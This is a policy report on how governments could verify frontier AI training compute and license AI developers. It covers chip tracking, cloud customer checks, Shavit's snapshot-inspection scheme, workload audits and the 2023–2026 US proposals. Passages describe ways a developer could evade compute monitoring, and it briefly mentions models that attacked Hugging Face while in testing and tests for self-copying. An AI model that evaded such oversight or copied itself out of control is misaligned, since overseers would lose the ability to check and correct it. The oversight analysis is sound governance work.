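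The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But in technical discussions, Nvidia's own representatives apparently told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could do the tracking. This account comes from Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer requests for comment.

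The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval the plan needed, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text released on 8 December contains three chip measures and that the House could vote that week. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) confirms that the Chip Security Act is one of the three.

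Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, like nuclear inspections, but the bill only calls them periodic. A larger limitation for a referee is that the bill covers only exported chips, and three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Even when a chip is exported, a referee can't tell from its location what it is calculating.

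### What cloud providers know

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which know each customer's name, how many chips the customer is using and for how long. Satellite images show none of this. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues that the American government should use this information. Cloud providers would verify the identity of customers who rent computing power above a threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The scheme is modeled on banking, where know-your-customer rules require banks to establish who their clients are.

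Egan and Heim also saw the scheme as a way to close a gap in export controls, which restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but not their rental over the internet. Unlike a seller, who can't take back a chip, a provider can suspend a customer's access at any moment.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and seven co-authors asked how much a provider could learn without reading its customers' data. They concluded that it could estimate both the type of workload, such as training or answering users, and the amount of compute, largely from information it already has. Take a customer who rents 20,000 H100 chips for 60 days:

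- Maximum: 20,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP
- At 40 percent utilisation: about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The provider can tell from the customer's bill alone that this customer could at most have just reached California's threshold. If the chips spent the whole time on one training run, that run almost certainly passed the EU's threshold. The provider has a harder time telling whether they did, and must infer it from signs such as how heavily the chips communicate with one another.

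The Commerce Department proposed two rules in 2024 that would have put parts of this into practice. The January proposal would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty did not cover American customers, who include most frontier developers.

The September proposal covered developers and cluster owners, and came closer to what a referee would need. It would have required quarterly reports from American companies that were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. Companies would also have had to report if they had or planned a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with an internal network faster than 300 gigabits per second. The network condition was meant to separate clusters built for one big job from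 ordinary collections of servers.

The department had not finalised either rule when President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025. That removed the instruction behind the September proposal. The identity checks in the January proposal were also based on an order about foreign cloud customers that Trump had signed in January 2021.

Reports from cloud providers would have other gaps. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI can train on chips they own, so no outside provider could report them. When a developer does rent chips, the provider may be a competitor, as when Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI. It also isn't always clear which company's total the compute should count toward. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may have no operational control over those chips,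 in which case it cannot move them to research.

A customer might also divide a workload to stay below a reporting threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) derives a way to detect this, using realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can observe. The evidence suggests that detection is likely feasible when the customer uses a single provider. If the customer spreads the work over several providers, someone would have to combine their records.

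### Checking the run itself: Shavit's scheme

The simplest way to find out what a developer trained is to ask it, but outsiders can rarely check the answer. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims made by 12 AI developers in public documents and found that readers could directly verify only 21 percent of them from the information released with them. The claims were about performance, safety and reliability, but outsiders face the same difficulty with figures on training compute.

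Shavit's scheme is the best-known attempt to let an inspector check a developer's account of a run without trusting the developer. It combines evidence from the chips with a record that the developer keeps, and works as follows:

1. **The chip saves a snapshot.** During training, each chip in a cluster holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's calculations, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip briefly and copies those weights to the owner's storage.
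2. **The firmware records a hash of the snapshot.** A hash is a short code calculated from a larger body of data. Any change to the data changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The firmware keeps the hash in memory that the owner can't alter, or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
3. **The developer keeps a training record.** Shavit calls it a transcript. It contains the settings of the run, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved along the way. The developer gives the inspector only hashes of this material.
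4. **The inspector examines a random sample of chips.** The sample comes from the directory of owners. For each chip, the inspector confirms the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of physical tampering.
5. **The developer accounts for each snapshot.** It loads the matching training record onto a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The inspector reruns a few short stretches of the training there, from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results with the record.
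6. **The inspector applies the rule.** If the record is genuine, it shows how much compute the run used, what data went in and how well the model performs. A developer that refuses to take part, or can't account for a snapshot, gives the inspector a reason to suspect a violation.

Step 5 depends on training being almost deterministic. The same settings and the same data in the same order lead to nearly the same weights, and the chance of arriving at those weights in some other way is negligible. Small differences in the hardware's arithmetic make two identical runs drift apart, which is one reason the inspector reruns short stretches and accepts an approximate match. Short reruns also save money. If a record has 1,000 checkpoints and the inspector reruns ten intervals, the check uses about 1 percent as much computing as the original training.

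The number of inspections follows from simple probability. If one randomly chosen chip has a chance q of containing evidence of the run, then n inspections find evidence with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. To reach a probability p, the inspector needs

n ≥ ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100 chips and the rule forbids training runs above 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Snapshots saved before a run passes that limit don't show a violation, since the owner could have stopped there, so Shavit calculates the chance of catching a run that continues to twice the limit. If the owner spreads the second half over a year, it occupies 314 chips at full speed, or 0.314 percent of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of having saved at least one in the past month. Inspecting a randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3 percent chance of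 finding a snapshot from the second half of the run, and a 90 percent chance of detection requires about 770 inspections spread over the year.

The table gives Shavit's results for three limits. The last column applies the same formula to a site with as much computing power as Colossus 2.

| Limit on the run, FLOP | H100s needed if it takes a year | Inspections a year, 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, 1,475,000 H100s |
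| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 | 24,300 | about 358,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 | about 11,400 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | about 890 |

Large runs are much easier to detect because they use more chips, so the scheme is reasonably suited to thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP but unworkable for small models. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor the whole world for runs of 10^25 FLOP, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumed a world stock equivalent to 30 million H100s and that each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year.

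Inspections like these would find a violation up to a month after the run ended. Shavit suggests catching violations in progress by setting the detection limit at a fraction of the legal limit and inspecting continuously, which requires more inspections.

Nobody can operate the scheme yet. Its hardest part is proving that a training record is the original and not a substitute that also fits the snapshot. In 2023 the methods for this were rules of thumb, some of which researchers had already defeated. As a partial remedy, developers could commit to their settings and data before a run begins by having the chip record a hash of them. But Shavit acknowledged that it isn't obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, where a model produces much of its training data as it goes. This was a minor problem in 2023 but has become serious as reinforcement learning has grown.

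Chips also could not reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. Owners would have to exempt some chips, so a clean inspection would show compliance only for the monitored ones.

### Auditing how a company divides its compute

Shavit's scheme checks whether a particular run broke a rule. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed auditing everything a company does with its chips, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The audit is meant to support a cap on research that makes AI more capable. Epoch AI found that final training runs take up only a small share of research spending, so the audit would be useful to a referee even without a cap.

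The company would keep a database of every workload on its chips. Each entry would list the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user responsible. Entries for research would also include the code and datasets, with links to any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it started. Entries for a model answering questions would record which model was used, the number of tokens and whether the conversation feeds into later training.

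The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the workloads, partly with AI and partly by hand. The most important category is capabilities research, which Dean and Larsen define broadly as any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that this definition is not precise. The company would publish each category's share of the compute every two weeks. In their example, 64 percent goes to capabilities research, 19 percent to serving customers, 2 percent to customer use that also feeds training, and 4 percent each to misuse filters and other research. The remaining 7 percent is idle.

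An independent auditor checks the figures. Dean and Larsen also want each disclosure to describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classed as not improving capabilities. A project's chance of selection is proportional to the compute it uses, so a company can't easily hide a large project among many small ones. If a tenth of the compute in this class actually went to capabilities research, the chance that all 30 draws would miss it is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. If only a fiftieth did, the chance is 55 percent. And drawing such a project helps only if someone can tell from the description, or from the underlying code, what the project was for.

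Dean and Larsen do not consider this basic version robust enough for a company under real pressure to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even for such a company. That figure is an estimate for a procedure that exists only as a proposal. In the blog version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

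If the 6 percent margin is a share of all the company's compute, an audit could easily distinguish a company that devotes 64 percent of its compute to capabilities research from one that devotes 20 percent. But it couldn't rule out a run above the American thresholds at a company with a million H100-equivalents, because 6 percent would be 60,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 48 days at 40 percent utilisation.

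Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the auditor's task into confirming that the chips it knows about are doing what the company says and confirming that the company has no others. Logs can help only with the first. For the second, the auditor needs the power contracts, sales records and cloud bills described above, so this cruder evidence remains useful even when a company shares its logs.

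There would also have to be enough auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rapid growth in auditing capacity and for oversight of the auditors. It proposes a scale of assurance levels so that readers know what an audit can and cannot establish. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### What works now and what needs new hardware

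Recent research has tried to do without the special firmware that Shavit's proposal depends on, because today's chips provide little usage data that an outsider can trust. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that the owner may have tampered with both the chip and the computer that controls it. It gives the chip tasks such as large matrix multiplications and uses timing and memory measurements to judge how busy the chip is. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the current a chip draws matches the work its owner has declared. It leaves open how often the method would raise alarms and how stable the readings are over time. Both methods concern individual chips, and a referee would need them to work across hundreds of thousands.

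Another approach is to monitor the traffic between the machines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, describes such a system in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Network taps record the traffic in the data centre. The owner keeps the recordings and gives the inspector only signed hashes of them. The inspector later picks recordings at random, and the owner must submit them for checking in a secure environment. The system needs extra equipment in the data centre but no new chips.

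*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes a way to monitor a cluster without either side having to trust the other's hardware. All data leaving the cluster passes through a device that the inspector controls, and the owner must show that a permitted computation would have produced randomly chosen parts of it. The better the permitted computation predicts the data, the less information the data could carry about the results of undeclared work.

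Monitoring with software alone would be cheapest because it needs no taps or new chips, but it is the least developed approach. *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, a forum post that tries to define the problem, argues that researchers should first find out whether any suitable computations exist.

| Method | What it can establish | State in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permits, satellite images, power data | Whether a site is large enough for a given run | Works now |
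| Sales records | Roughly how much compute each company owns | Works now |
| Location checks | The region an exported chip is in | Feasible by Nvidia's reported private account; bill before Congress |
| Cloud billing records | The most compute a customer could have used | Technically possible now; the proposed American reporting rules never took effect in 2024 |
| Audited workload logs | How a company divides its compute | Proposal that could use existing chips |
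| Network taps | Whether declared work matches the traffic | Design that needs added equipment |
| Current and timing measurements | Whether a chip is busy, or doing what its owner declared | Laboratory research |
| Weight snapshots | The history of a particular run | Needs trusted firmware and a solution to the proof problem |

A government could therefore begin with the first four to learn who can carry out a frontier run. It would still rely on the developer to report how much compute a run actually used, backed by penalties for lying and perhaps by an auditor.

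### Trade secrets, privacy and runs across several sites

Developers have good reason to worry about their secrets, because a complete training record contains the data, settings and weights, which together would let a competitor reproduce the model. Shavit's scheme and the network-tap design let an inspector check the record without taking it away. The inspector holds only hashes, and the material itself appears only inside a sealed environment. This is convincing in principle, but someone has to build an environment that both sides trust, and Shavit concedes that keeping suitable clusters running may be quite challenging. An audit of workload logs offers less protection, because the auditor has to read about unreleased projects to judge them.

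Customers' privacy is easier to protect when a monitor only needs to know how much compute they used, which a cloud provider can work out from its bills. Dean and Larsen's logs would also include transcripts of conversations with models, except for customers whose contracts say that the company keeps none of their data. For those customers, the logs would still show the model and the number of tokens. This exception protects confidential business, but it gives the auditor less evidence of what that part of the compute was used for.

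The data that a referee collects would also attract spies and thieves. A chip registry would show where the world's AI hardware is, and quarterly reports would show which training runs each company planned. Hashing would not protect these records, because officials have to be able to read them. Companies could keep the detailed evidence and hand over only what a rule requires. This would reduce the damage from a leak, but the government would have less to analyse when something looked wrong.

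False alarms are also a risk, especially between countries. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of the network-tap proposal, cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons in Iraq as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs. It argues that both sides should test the system for typical errors in advance and agree on the steps for determining whether an alarm came from a fault or from bad faith.

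Cost would affect whether companies accept monitoring. Shavit suggests they might tolerate a system that added 1 percent to training costs but would resist one that added 20 percent. Developers would have to store checkpoints, which can take up terabytes each, until an inspector came.

Developers can also spread a run over several data centres, as Google did with its Gemini Ultra model in 2023. A referee that inspected one site at a time would then see only part of the run. Chip snapshots and company audits work better, since a snapshot records the same weights wherever the chip is, and an audit covers all of a company's sites. Several companies could still share a run, with each using only a small fraction of its chips. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one and sampling from the world's entire stock of chips, which takes many more inspections and is probably practical only for the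 largest runs. It also requires access to chips in every country that has many of them. When Congress moved in July 2026 to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

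## What would a licence for frontier AI involve?

Unlike monitoring, a licensing rule can stop a company from starting a training run or releasing a model. One test of whether a proposal is a licence is what happens if the official in charge does nothing. Under a licence, the company can't start the run or release the model. If the rule only requires tests or government access, the company can go ahead once it has filed its papers or the waiting period has ended. Under an emergency power, it can go ahead until someone orders it to stop. By this test, none of the main federal proposals of 2025 and 2026 is a licence to train or release a model, although several people behind them asked for one in 2023.

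### Four things a government could license

| Activity that needs a licence | What the applicant would have to show | When the state could refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating a large cluster | A secure site, known customers, reliable usage records | The operator can't protect model weights or account for its chips |
| Training a frontier model | The planned compute, tests of earlier models, the results that would make it stop | The safeguards are too weak for what the model may be able to do |
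| Releasing a frontier model | Test results and evidence that the safeguards work | The remaining risk is too high |
| Being a frontier developer | Competent staff, good security, an honest record | The company has lied, hidden accidents or broken earlier conditions |

A cluster licence is the easiest to enforce, because large sites are hard to hide, but it gives officials little information about any particular model. Only a training licence can prevent a dangerous model from existing, but officials would have to judge a model that nobody has tested. They could grant permission in stages. For example, a developer planning a run of 10^27 FLOP might have to stop for tests at 10^26 and again at 3 × 10^26.

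A release licence lets officials examine a finished model. But the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing at OpenAI, so a release licence would have come too late. A thief could also steal the weights before release. A developer licence covers the company's conduct at every stage, though a careful company can still build a dangerous model.

Governments can combine these licences. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, certifies the design of an airliner, the factory, each finished aircraft, the airline and the pilots.

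### The proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits and specific safety tests, such as one for whether a model can copy itself to other computers. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies.

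Six days later Altman and two colleagues published *Governance of superintelligence* on OpenAI's website. They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI efforts above a threshold of capability or computing power. This authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence.

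Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) was the most detailed of the companies' plans. Developers of the most capable models would need a licence, and its conditions would include advance notice of large training runs, outside testing before release and several checkpoints along the way. The models could run only in licensed data centres, whose operators would have to meet security requirements and know who their customers were. Microsoft was one of the few companies that could have run such data centres.

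In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They described requiring a licence to release frontier models widely, and perhaps another to develop them, as a way to prevent violations instead of punishing them afterwards. But they thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and that imposing it on the models that existed then could be excessive. They recommended that governments start with safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were doing.

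In September 2023, senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework calling for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report accidents. The body could also audit applicants. The framework set no compute threshold and did not define how safe a model must be.

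### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in June 2026

Three years later, OpenAI no longer asked for a licence. On 2 June 2026 it published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate frontier models before release. In a clause-by-clause critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so how well the requirement worked would depend on CAISI's staffing. Companies would also undergo yearly audits and could be liable for severe harms, though the blueprint doesn't work out the liability standard.

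Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework* came eight days later and went further. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, the disputed lower threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted reports and the most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review stating any disagreement with the company's conclusions.

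A government agency could step in if:

- the company had not completed or published the required reports or evaluation,
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest,
- the evaluator had too little time or access, or
- the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options and suggests a government could start with a lighter version.

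Anthropic's framework does not require approval to train or release a model. Khan calls it an "FAA-style" regime, but the FAA must certify an airliner before it carries passengers. Quartz (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI with cars, aviation and medicines. American car regulation is the closest of the three to Anthropic's proposal, since manufacturers certify their own cars and the government can order a recall.

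### What Congress has considered

Hawley and Blumenthal had also moved away from licensing. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced in the U.S. Senate that September, would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a supportive analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that developers would have to disclose information about their systems before deploying them. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a company that released one without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in the tests.

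In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Like California's SB 53, it would require reports. It would also require regular assessments by independent auditors. The auditors would need a federal licence, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists no approval step for models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it harmful as written because it would override state laws. He also noted that a company might not have to do anything meaningful if an auditor found its safeguards inadequate.

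The draft never became a bill, but Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a new version of its frontier provisions in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no step after the House sent it to committee on 23 July. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. This resembles a licence to be a developer, except that the statement covers only such things as the company's name, owners and contact details, and the bill gives officials no power to reject a complete and truthful one.

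Again, the bill requires a real licence only for auditors. An auditor must prove that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate, and it can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe. Only "very large" developers need a licensed auditor, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If the auditor recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The bill leaves later regulations to settle when a developer must make the changes, so it only partly addresses Bullock's objection.

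The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. This emergency power and its penalties are much stronger than anything in the June draft. Officials could learn of a danger from auditors, the public or developers. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers would also have to send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it.

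Democratic senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency a frontier model's weights and the software to run it at least 21 days before release, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. The bill defines frontier models by their capabilities, using evaluations developed by a federal board. The agency would advise the company on any threats it found, but the company could ignore the advice. The bill also would not prevent the company from releasing the model before the agency had finished its tests. A company that failed to provide access would be fined at least $100,000 a day.

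Another effort, by Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, had the best prospects in early September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who thought it was the only bill with a chance before 2027. Companies would have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted the bill to let the federal government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. This could have come close to a licence, depending on whether companies had to wait for a decision. But the talks had stalled by 29 September, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported Cruz's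 view that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

AI companies have also proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry, according to King & Spalding. Stockbrokers must register with FINRA to do business, and it can suspend or expel them. Membership of an AI version could become a licence to be a developer if the government made it compulsory, but the proposal as reported leaves open whether it would.

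| Proposal | Does the developer need approval? | Can the government stop a model? | Last known status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley-Blumenthal Act | No, but it must take part in evaluation before release | Only if the developer fails to take part | Introduced September 2025; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No, but CAISI evaluates the model first | No | Company proposal |
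| Anthropic's framework | No | Yes, for listed failures or a finding of significant risk | Company proposal |
| Great American AI Act | No | No | Draft; its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July |
| FRONTIER Act | No, but large developers must register | Yes, in an emergency | In House committee |
| Secure AI Act | No, but the NSA gets 21 days' access | No | Introduced July 2026 |
| Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune bill | Not settled | Under discussion | Talks stalled in September |
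| FINRA-style body | Not settled | Not settled | Under discussion |

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must start again. Another plan, described in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to take emergency action against a dangerous system. Representative Ro Khanna's five-point plan, as reported by Gold, includes certification of new models, which could be a true licence, depending on the details.

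The proposals differ in what officials could do if they found a danger just before a release. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March 2027, and on 20 February government scientists conclude that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Under Warner's bill, the developer would receive advice and could release the model on schedule. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could report the danger but not prevent the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order that day, which would last until 6 April at the latest. A final order would last another 90 days and could be renewed. Under a release licence, officials would not need an order, because the developer would have to satisfy them before releasing the model.

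### What standard would an inspector apply?

An inspector who can refuse a licence needs a standard for refusing it. The industries that people compare with AI have such standards, but each took decades to develop them.

| | Evidence | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airliners | Engineering analysis, ground and flight tests | A catastrophic failure of a system should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours |
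| Medicines | Laboratory studies and clinical trials | Substantial evidence that the drug works, with benefits that outweigh its risks |
| Nuclear reactors | Design review and calculated accident probabilities | A common benchmark is less than one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation |
| Frontier AI | Capability tests, attacks on safeguards, company risk reports | No agreed standard |

Engineers calculate an airliner's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, rather than flying it for a billion hours to test it. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation depends on the failures being independent, so engineers try to make sure that they are.

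This calculation is poorly suited to AI safeguards. Suppose a model's training stops 99 percent of dangerous requests and a separate filter stops 99 percent of the rest. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in 10,000 gets through. But an attacker can keep trying, and the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63 percent. An attacker who finds a trick that defeats both safeguards can use it every time.

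Direct testing doesn't fill the gap either. If a tester makes n independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. With 30,000 attempts, that limit is one in 10,000. A service that received a billion requests a day could still give 100,000 dangerous answers daily if all the requests resembled those in the test. Most users never ask for anything dangerous, so the real number would be much lower, but the people who do ask may be more inventive than the testers.

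Khan finds the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint. Researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates its own development, and they lack agreed methods even for testing dangerous cyber and biological skills. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term. Anthropic concedes in its framework that frontier AI evaluation is a young field and that there isn't yet a mature group of independent evaluators.

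Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This resembles the test for medicines, but a patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and most of the risk, while a model may benefit its users and endanger everyone else. Suppose a model would save 200 lives a year through medical research and has a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. The expected death toll is 100 a year, so the model passes a simple comparison of lives saved and lost. Many people would still reject that trade, and the bill doesn't explain how an auditor should decide.

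The history of drug regulation suggests that a regulator can start work before it has a complete standard. Under a 1938 American law, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey used this power to hold back thalidomide by repeatedly asking for more evidence. The drug, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Congress did not require FDA approval before sale, or proof that a drug works, until 1962. The equivalent first step for AI would be a waiting period during which an agency could object. Neither Warner's bill nor OpenAI's blueprint provides for one.

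### Capture by the companies

Critics of licensing fear that the largest companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. The cost alone could help them. A $10 million application would take 20 percent of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $50 million but only 0.05 percent of one that earns $20 billion. Thresholds such as Anthropic's exempt the smaller company but don't remove the problem for one that is growing. Khan compares the duties in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it enters the frontier.

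President Trump drew a different conclusion from the companies' support for regulation. In a post linked in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, and he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Both suspicions can't be true of the same rule, because a rule that ruined the leading companies wouldn't protect them from competitors. What the companies stand to gain depends on the details, which they have had a large part in writing.

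Companies can also gain too much influence over their auditors. Bullock expects that auditors chosen and paid by AI companies would compete to cause the least trouble, restrained mainly by the risk of lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would remove most of that restraint by giving licensed auditors immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for willful misconduct, and would rely instead on the threat of losing their licences. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and having the government assign them to companies at random, which addresses the conflict of interest more directly.

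Even an established regulator can depend too much on the companies it oversees. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, and it relied heavily on Boeing's staff when it certified the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had a precise standard and full power to refuse certification, so an AI regulator with neither would need to be more careful. One remedy is for government officials to do the assessments themselves. Khan notes that with about five frontier developers, this might be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of assessors.

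Many campaign groups want the government to set at least the standards. In a letter to Senate leaders published in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies". A body on the FINRA model would conflict with this request if the companies could write its rules without a government agency's approval.

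### Free speech

Under the First Amendment, American courts are suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software. It held that the government's export licensing rules for such code unlawfully restrained speech in advance. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding, but a developer could make a similar argument against needing a licence to publish a model's weights.

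The argument is weaker against a licence for a cluster, which regulates a building and its machines, or for a training run, which publishes nothing. A licensing law could also include safeguards like those the Supreme Court required in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before anyone showed them. The censor had to carry the burden of proof, any restraint before a court ruled had to be brief, and the court had to rule promptly.

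The FRONTIER Act meets some of these conditions. The government must prove its case in a hearing on a provisional order. But no court could review the merits of that order until the Secretary issued a final one, which could take 45 days. A developer could still challenge the law's constitutionality at any time. Whether a 45-day wait is brief enough depends on whether judges treat releasing a model as speech, conduct or something in between, which no court has settled.

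### Delay and abuse of power

The White House has warned that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the United States against China, Biometric Update reported in an article on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. How serious this objection is depends on how long each review takes. Kumar and Manning forecast about 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If each review took 21 days, one team reviewing them one at a time would need 294 to 336 days a year, so an agency with three or four teams could keep up even when releases coincided. If reviews instead took about ten months, the FDA's target for a standard drug review, a dozen models would be waiting at any time, and competitors might have overtaken many of them before approval.

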